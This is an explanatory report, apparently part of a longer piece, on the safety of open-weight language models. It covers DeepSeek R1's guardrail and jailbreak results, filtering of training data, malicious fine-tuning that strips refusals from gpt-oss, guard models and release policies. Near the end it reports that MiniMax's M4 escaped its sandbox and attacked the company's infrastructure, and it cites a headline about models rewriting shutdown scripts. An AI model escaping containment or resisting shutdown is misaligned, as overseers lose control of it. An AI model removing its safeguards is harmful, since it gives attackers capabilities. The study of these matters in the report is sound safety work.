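The guardrail makes the service safer by removing answers, including some safe ones. On direct questions, it reduced unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and safe answers by 5 points, so it removed about three safe answers for every ten unsafe ones. Users with ordinary requests would lose far fewer safe answers, since every question in this test concerned a risky subject.

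The guardrail's effect varied by subject. On questions about illegal activity, it cut unsafe answers from 28.9% to 6.6% and raised refusals from 8.6% to 39.1%. On questions about harm to people, 13.0% of the answers were still unsafe with the guardrail on. V3 may never have reviewed some of those answers, because it would have skipped any question that contained none of the keywords.

DeepSeek also used public tests, whose results are harder to interpret. On HarmBench, where R1 did badly on copyright questions, the guardrail raised its safety score from 35.0 to 89.3. DeepSeek gives R1's average over six public tests as 95.0 with the guardrail and 85.9 without it. But it reports a score without the guardrail only for HarmBench, and the 85.9 average is correct only if the other five scores are the same with and without the guardrail. That average is therefore a poor guide to how the downloaded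 model would do on those five tests.

In a test of 9,330 questions across 50 languages, the guardrail raised R1's safety score from 74.2% to 85.9%. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so replacing an unsafe answer with a refusal gained four of the five possible points.

The "R1 alone" column applies to anyone who downloads R1. If users of the invoicing app sent 1,000 jailbroken requests like those in DeepSeek's test, the downloaded model would give about 859 unsafe answers, compared with 43 on DeepSeek's service. The firm could close much of that gap by adding a system similar to DeepSeek's, as DeepSeek recommends. DeepSeek has published the full review prompt and V3's weights. The firm would have to write its own keyword list, because DeepSeek describes its list but hasn't published it, and run a second model as large as R1 or find a smaller substitute.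 It could also change the standards to suit its app.

Jailbreaks also work on closed models. DeepSeek tested its competitors as complete services, including any guardrails, and jailbreaks still drew unsafe answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2% of the time and from GPT-4o 30.4% of the time. With its own guardrail, R1 gave unsafe answers much less often than either, though it refused nearly everything. Without the guardrail, it gave unsafe answers about three times as often as they did.

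### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals would be much less useful to an attacker. That makes filtering the training data attractive to a lab that plans to publish weights.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this cut made a difference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing and then compared them. The two models had similar general ability, but o4-mini's biology data had not been cut in this way. The cut had no substantial effect on biology scores.

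That is disappointing but not very surprising, because a model can probably still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents. OpenAI also suggests a more hopeful reading, that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more of the relevant material and got a better result. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their filter first looks for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest, so that ordinary biology articles aren't removed just for containing blocklisted terms. The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

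A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, including many harmless ones. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, but the researchers saw no loss of general ability on standard tests.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, harmless in themselves, on subjects related to biological threats. A model can score 46% on the usual set just by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

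The filtered models did poorly on the remaining questions, as intended. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier defences added after pretraining had withstood. Retraining them on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring back the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training. With a safeguard that fragile, a firm like the one behind the invoicing app could remove it just by training the model on invoices.

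O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps would be a large obstacle for someone with the necessary skill and equipment, but they think good training data may be harder to get. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

#### When the information is in the prompt

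A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the model.

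This is a serious gap for agents, which often have a search tool. But someone who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. How much it adds probably depends on how much expertise it takes to find and understand the source. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues expect that a model that knows a subject may also search it better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

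#### Can filtering be more precise?

Removing whole documents throws away a lot of useful text. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related knowledge of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but training did not teach the model to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

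The method worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

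*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained the model to get worse at the unwanted subject during pretraining, alongside its normal training on filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone did.

These results are tentative because they come from small models and stand-in subjects. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the measured advantage of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse under a different version of the attack.

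#### What filtering can't remove

Filtering training data suits narrow technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It would do almost nothing to stop a model from writing a fake bank email, which requires knowing how banks write to customers and how to sound urgent. Models learn both from harmless text. To remove those abilities, a lab would have to make the model bad at writing legitimate letters too.

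Some researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining found that their models became harder to train to respond safely, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. But when Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content, their models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

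Hacking is harder to classify. It requires technical knowledge, but attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it among the cases where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. One method simulates an attacker's retraining during the lab's own training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another links harmful and harmless abilities, so that retraining the model for harm also makes it worse at harmless tasks.

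Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested these two methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Simple, well-known attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

Earlier defences also tended to do worse when other researchers tested them than in the papers that introduced them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that retraining difficult. A lab should not rely on this kind of training alone when deciding what to publish.

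### Guard models that deployers can install

Several labs release separate guard models, which check prompts and answers much as V3 does for DeepSeek's service. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard, first published in 2023, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. These models are much smaller than a frontier model, so an ordinary firm can afford to run one. According to *TRACE* (2026), Llama Guard has grown from 7 billion parameters in its first version to 12 billion in its fourth, and Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion.

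The guard models differ in how much the firm can adjust. *TRACE* lists neither Llama Guard nor Qwen3Guard as supporting custom risk categories, but Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial material as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

Qwen3Guard also comes in two forms, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). One checks a whole prompt or answer. The other checks after every token, so an app could stop a fake bank email partway through instead of withdrawing it afterwards.

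OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a more flexible guard model, which takes a policy written by the deployer and reasons about whether a message or an answer complies with it. A company that trains staff to recognise fraud could allow fake bank emails if they carry a warning, while the invoicing company could forbid them and allow firm payment reminders. Neither would have to retrain the model.

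This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test of applying several policies at once, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A firm with a large collection of past cases may therefore prefer to train its own classifier.

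*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares all three families on a multilingual test. Its developers make a rival guard model, so the comparison is not neutral.

| Guard model | Parameters | What the deployer can adjust | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | No custom categories | 75.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | No custom categories | 63.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8 billion | Strict or loose mode | 78.9 |
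| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8 billion | Strict or loose mode | 87.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | The whole policy | 84.7 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than the older and smaller Llama Guard 3, so the newest version is not always the best. Qwen3Guard scored more than eight points higher in loose mode than in strict mode, which suggests that the test's labellers regarded many controversial cases as safe. A firm with stricter rules might find strict mode more accurate. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored 82.6 in loose mode, so even a laptop app could include a reasonable guard.

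All of these protections work only if the person running the model uses them. A guard model can stop the invoicing firm's customers from using its app for fraud, but it can't stop a fraudster who downloads the main model and runs it without the guard.

### What outsiders can repair and defend

Open weights also make some safety work possible. The release of R1 let independent researchers study the internals of a near-frontier model. Attempts such as SafeReAct to restore reasoning models' refusals also required access to the weights. With only a hosted service, the same researchers could have reported that a model had become less safe, but they couldn't have repaired it themselves.

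Open weights also help researchers test defences. O'Brien and colleagues published the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a year later other researchers used them to show that the measured advantage of filtering data was less certain than it had seemed. Labs that filter data for closed models rarely give outsiders the chance to find such a mistake.

A firm can also make a downloaded model safer for its own use. OpenAI notes that developers can train gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. Developers can also monitor its reasoning. A security team can look for weaknesses in confidential code without sending it to another company, and a clinic can keep patient records on its own machines.

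Even the lack of central control can help users. When OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic, people who used it through ChatGPT got the change whether they wanted it or not. A firm that runs its own copy of a model can test each new version and keep the old one if it is better, though its copy also keeps any faults the firm hasn't noticed.

These benefits don't cancel the risks, because a repaired model protects only the people who choose to use it, and anyone who wants the unrepaired version can still get it. The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest when the worst misuse would be limited, or when defenders would gain more than attackers.

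### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, several of which concern the limits of filtering training data. Researchers don't know whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Filters also have to work across many languages and on images as well as text. If a filter fails, the lab may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

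Safeguards are also hard to test. A safeguard may withstand one kind of alteration and fail against another, and trying every combination would cost too much. Two groups that test the same safeguard with different settings can reach opposite conclusions. There are also too many altered models for anyone to test them all.

A lab could release a model in stages to learn more before it loses control of the weights. One proposal is to give users part of the model and keep the rest on the lab's servers, so that the lab can still withdraw access. But the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another proposal is to encrypt the model so that it works only with the lab's help. Current encryption methods can handle tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open models have trillions.

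Models are hard to trace after release. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning, compressing the model or merging it with another can erase it. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. Checking a site like Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle models derived from several others. Better tracing could show which releases people misuse most, though it wouldn't stop a fraudster from using them.

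Labs could also report more about what they already do. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, though some of those passages were about later training stages. None mentioned training the model to resist alteration, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies. Only OpenAI reported retraining its model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might before releasing it. Labs may use methods they don't document, so these counts don't prove that the work wasn't done.

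## How does a lab decide whether to release the weights?

A lab can withdraw a hosted service but not weights that people have downloaded, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before launching a service.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how much stronger. Suppose a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month if it is safe, but does 100 units of harm a month if it has a dangerous ability that the lab's tests missed. On a hosted service, the lab notices after two months and withdraws the model. Downloaded copies stay in use for two years. If $p$ is the chance that the tests missed something, the expected values over two years are

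$$V_{\text{hosted}}=24(1-p)-200p \qquad V_{\text{weights}}=24(1-p)-2400p$$

Launching the service is worthwhile if $p$ is below 10.7%, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 1.0%. Open weights may bring benefits that a service doesn't, such as research on the model's internals, but doubling the benefit would raise the 1.0% limit to only about 2%.

A decision to wait is easier to undo than a decision to release, because the lab can still publish the weights later. The main drawback of waiting is that open models improve quickly, so a model that would have been the best available in September may be ordinary by December.

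The lab also has to think about what other people could later turn the model into. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and still released it as a hosted product. With gpt-oss, released the same year, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone who downloaded the model could modify it to reach that level.

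### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before gpt-oss, labs usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In the OpenAI study that also measured the effect of cutting gpt-oss's biology data, Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the version the lab publishes, and that a determined attacker would alter the model first. So they applied malicious fine-tuning to the larger gpt-oss model, using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

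The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

Next, the researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It practised on specialist biology questions with a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself. The researchers left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

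Refusals can hide a model's ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, because it refused to answer, but during malicious fine-tuning its score rose above the human experts'. The model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

The researchers compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both domains. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity.

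Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which attackers could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests, slightly ahead of R1 on another, and within the margin of error of all three models on Gryphon Free Response. It was clearly ahead only on a troubleshooting test, where the released gpt-oss also beat the other models.

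These comparisons probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same malicious training. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is less reassuring about how far gpt-oss is below the High threshold. OpenAI argues that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below the threshold. If o3 is only just below it, gpt-oss has little margin, and people will still have copies of the model when better training methods appear.

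### What OpenAI's outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, but it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

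METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented in its table, presumably because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six suggestions for further tests.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not already done better than experts, so an error in it could have changed the conclusion. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that overstated models' performance and retested every model. After METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, OpenAI also added protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors. This made the malicious training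 a harder test of gpt-oss.

METR had less success when it asked how OpenAI decides that a model is High, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore read gpt-oss's scores but can't check how close they are to the thresholds.

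The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. Someone with much less money could start from that version. This omission matters particularly because the test was meant to support an irreversible decision, and OpenAI can't prevent such retraining after the release.

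METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

While OpenAI's study concerned one release, DeepSeek published a general rule on December 3, 2026, in a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights.

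The policy covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, deception and power-seeking in this domain (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

In each domain, evaluators first assess what the model can do and whether it tends to do it, then whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model could pass as a hosted service, where DeepSeek controls the guardrail, but fail as a download.

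DeepSeek also compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading models available only through controlled access. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the resulting tiers most fully.

| Tier | How the model compares in a domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
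| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other models can do. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

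For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, which should favour filtering the training data over adding a guardrail that a fraudster will leave out. The policy also relies partly on licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. These measures are weaker, because the MIT licence that DeepSeek normally uses places no limits on how people use a model.

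#### Tests without guardrails

According to Liu, DeepSeek will run tests without its hosted service's guardrail on every model it plans to publish. R1 gave far more unsafe answers to jailbreaks without the guardrail, which shows why these tests are necessary.

This is still an easier test than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Turning off a guardrail doesn't remove the refusals the model learned in training, and an attacker can remove those too. If a model refuses to answer questions about a dangerous virus, the test may record little ability, as happened when the released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response. DeepSeek could then place the model in L1 when a retrained copy would belong in L2. Press accounts of the policy mention no requirement to retrain a model before assigning its tier.

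The same problem can make a model look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, because it owns o3, but DeepSeek has no such version of Claude or GPT. If a closed model refuses some questions, its score will understate its ability, and DeepSeek's model may reach L3 too easily. That mistake would at least lead to a more cautious decision.

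#### Who gives permission

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts.

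DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish the weights of an L2 or L3 model, but not of an L1 model. The committee therefore depends on the evaluators to put each model in the right tier. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires those evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for a team with a launch deadline to influence the result.

But most of the committee's members still work for a lab that wants to release competitive models, and any outside expert the committee invites may have no vote. Liu doubts that AI companies will always keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

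DeepSeek promises to use each model card to confirm that it has completed the assessment, name the domains it covered, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. A firm building an app on the model would learn that DeepSeek had considered cyberattacks, but might not learn how close the model came to a red line.

The policy may not yet have faced a difficult case. According to 范 (2026, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*), Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in every dangerous domain it tested. This finding suggests that the model would have been in L1.

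### A model that leads in only one domain

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each domain and ignores its overall ranking. Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model mostly on code. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous ability.

| Domain | New model | Best open-weight model | Closed frontier | Tier |
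|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 74 | 70 | 82 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 61 | 78 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 44 | 57 | L1 |
| Average | 51.75 | 58.25 | 70.75 | – |

The new model's cyberattack score is four points higher than that of any model an attacker can already download. Its weakness in chemistry doesn't make it less useful to someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers. But its average score is 6.5 points below that of the best open-weight model, so if DeepSeek used the average, it would put the model in L1 and could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment.

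DeepSeek can't release the model for the three L1 domains and withhold it for the fourth, because a download contains the whole model. In practice, the L2 result in cyberattacks should therefore determine how DeepSeek handles the release. DeepSeek would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, and would have to consider a staged release. A cyberattack score of 83 would put the model above the closed frontier and in L3.

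DeepSeek could instead try to reduce the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A score of 68 would put the model back in L1, but DeepSeek would have to check that a small amount of retraining didn't restore the lost six points.

Someone also has to choose the tests. If the cyberattack score averages ten skills, a model that leads in one of them could still be rated L1, which is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

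### Does the accepted level of risk rise with every release?

OpenAI and DeepSeek both consider a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. If a fraudster already has a free model that writes convincing fake bank emails, withholding another one will protect very few people and deprive legitimate users of its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

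The difficulty is that each release changes what the next one is compared with. If $R_n$ is the total risk after $n$ releases, the marginal risk of the latest is

$$\Delta_n=R_n-R_{n-1}$$

and the total increase after $n$ releases is $\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_n$. Every term can be small while the sum becomes large.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 on a test of cyberattack ability, and labs consider an increase of three points acceptable. If each new model scores three points higher than the last, the best open-weight model scores 100 after ten releases. No lab has accepted an increase of more than three points, but the public now has a model that scores 30 points higher, which the same labs might have refused to release at the start.

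DeepSeek's L1 tier doesn't allow this by itself, because an L1 model has to be below the strongest open-weight model. Only an L2 or L3 release, or one by another lab, can raise the level. DeepSeek's answer to the problem is to require a red-line analysis for both of these tiers. If the red line in the example were at 90, the sixth release, at 88, would be acceptable, but the seventh, at 91, would not. With a required margin of five points, the sixth would fail too. (A real red line concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a single score is only a rough substitute.)

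#### What the red lines don't cover

The red lines work less well when another lab has already crossed them, because a model's tier depends on what other labs have released. Suppose a less careful lab publishes a model that scores 95, and DeepSeek's next model scores 93. DeepSeek's model is beyond the red line, but it falls into L1 because it scores below the strongest open-weight model. The L1 rules don't require a red-line analysis or committee approval. DeepSeek could still stop the release, since the model must pass a safety assessment and the company records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution.

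Publishing the second model could add risk even though attackers would already have the first, because the second could be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or better in another language. The weights of MiniMax's 2.74-trillion-parameter M4, for example, would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. Many more people could use a model with similar hacking skills that ran on a laptop, although a comparison of test scores would show no increase in capability.

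The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. Open models are roughly three months behind closed ones, so a capability level that belongs in L3 today could soon belong in L2, and then in L1. Where the red line does not block a release, the top tier may therefore only delay it by months.

Marginal risk is still useful, because a lab that ignored it would have to treat a copy of an existing model as if it were the first of its kind. Comparisons can also count the benefits to defenders, which DeepSeek cites in favour of open weights. If those benefits are larger than the help a release gives attackers, the release could improve safety. Both are hard to estimate, especially in biology, where an attack may need to succeed only once.

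#### Who decides where the red line is?

DeepSeek's red lines help guard against rising risk only if the company doesn't move them and honestly assesses how close its models are to crossing them. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy cites red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

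For every kind of harm, evaluators must record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the model adds. These records should help the committee notice a weak argument. They give outsiders much less protection, because the company could, without outsiders knowing, accept a margin this year that it would have rejected last year. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin.

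METR made the same complaint about OpenAI's thresholds. Labs have some good reasons to keep details private. A full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself be dangerous, and a lab may want to keep its test questions out of other companies' training data. But those reasons apply less to the threshold. A lab could publish which expert scores a model must stay below, and by how much, without revealing the questions. It could also let an outside reviewer see the whole analysis before release, with more time and a broader scope than OpenAI gave METR.

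### Meta's changing position

Meta once made the marginal-risk argument with a much simpler comparison. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. The search-engine comparison is reasonable for a model that recites facts, but poor for an agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network.

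Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was more specific. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack unless it could reduce the risk, and it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. The rule for stopping development also has the problem of the rising baseline, because once one model has this ability, the next model with it would not "uniquely" enable an attack.

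In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best work private. It no longer presents openness as the natural choice for its strongest models, though Muse Spark Open shows that it has not abandoned open weights.

### Releasing in stages or holding something back

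Before releasing the weights, a lab can offer the model only through its own API for a period, such as the 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and look for problems while it can still withdraw the model.

A hosted trial is good at finding ordinary mistakes and common jailbreaks. If a fault appears once in a million conversations and the service handles a million a day, about 12 cases will occur in 12 days, and the lab may notice some of them. But the trial won't reveal faults that appear only after someone retrains the model, so it can't replace testing the model with malicious fine-tuning. The lab could learn more by giving a few outside researchers the weights under a contract, though one of them might leak the file.

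MiniMax has gone further with M4, which it describes as its most intelligent model yet. The company restricted some capabilities in the public release and plans to provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China, according to an article in the state-run *Global Times*, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

MiniMax gave unusually concrete reasons for its decision. During testing and reinforcement learning, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several weaknesses to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response.

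Those results would be hard to dismiss with a marginal-risk argument, because few people could have downloaded a comparable model. How long the restriction lasts depends on whether MiniMax removed the skills from the public version or only trained it to refuse, but Ma's article doesn't describe the method.

A lab that restricts access must also decide which defenders to trust. An approved laboratory in China could use M4's full abilities to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and if the laboratory shared its repairs, everyone who used that software would benefit. A hospital security team in another country, without approval, couldn't use the same abilities to check its private code. An attacker who restored those abilities in a downloaded copy would have a better tool than the hospital.

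## What do outside tests find after release, and does the next model change?

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, and the lab can use the results when it trains the next one. DeepSeek is the best case to follow because outsiders have tested its models repeatedly since R1 came out in January 2025, and the company has released several successors.

### The first tests of R1

Three groups published early tests of DeepSeek's R1 model. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested it with the University of Pennsylvania. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with a closed OpenAI model. Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested R1 in Chinese (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*).

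| Test | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | 50 from HarmBench, each attacked by a jailbreaking program | Every attack worked |
| Arrieta and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter version | 1,260 harmful prompts in varied styles | 12.0% unsafe answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full R1 | Risky questions in Chinese | No harmful answers, 67.6% refusals |

Cisco's sample is small but large enough to support the main finding. If the attack worked on a share $q$ of such prompts, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be $q^{50}$, which is below 5% unless $q$ is at least 94%. Comparisons with other models are less certain. SecurityWeek reported that the attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1, but only two prompts separated it from the model at 96%.

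Cisco also suggested that R1's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test can't show that, because it compared finished models from different labs, and those models may also have had very different amounts of safety training. Cisco had a commercial interest too, since it recommended that companies buy third-party guardrails, which it sells.

Arrieta and colleagues spread their prompts evenly over 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five forms of persuasion. OpenAI's o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of them, a tenth of the R1 version's rate. The R1 version did worst on prompts about financial crime and theft.

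That comparison favours o3-mini in two ways. The full R1 was too large for the researchers' hardware, so they tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. OpenAI's service also blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe answers. The R1 version had no such filter. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered 2.2% unsafely. The researchers rechecked only the answers that an automated judge flagged as unsafe or unclear, so they may have missed unsafe answers from either model.

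Zhang and colleagues based their test on TC260's list of 31 risks. R1 refused 94% of the questions about violating "socialist core values" but only 32% of those about discrimination. Its overall refusal rate was ten percentage points below that of the best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B, although most of the comparison models were much older and smaller. The researchers warn that their choice of questions and marking criteria may have biased the results.

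The same model could fail every time in one test and never give a harmful answer in another because the testers asked for different things in different ways. Cisco used a program designed to defeat refusals, while the Chinese test asked its questions without jailbreaks. DeepSeek found a similar pattern in its own tests, where the share of R1's answers that were unsafe rose from 25% to 86% once jailbreaks were added.

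### Later DeepSeek models

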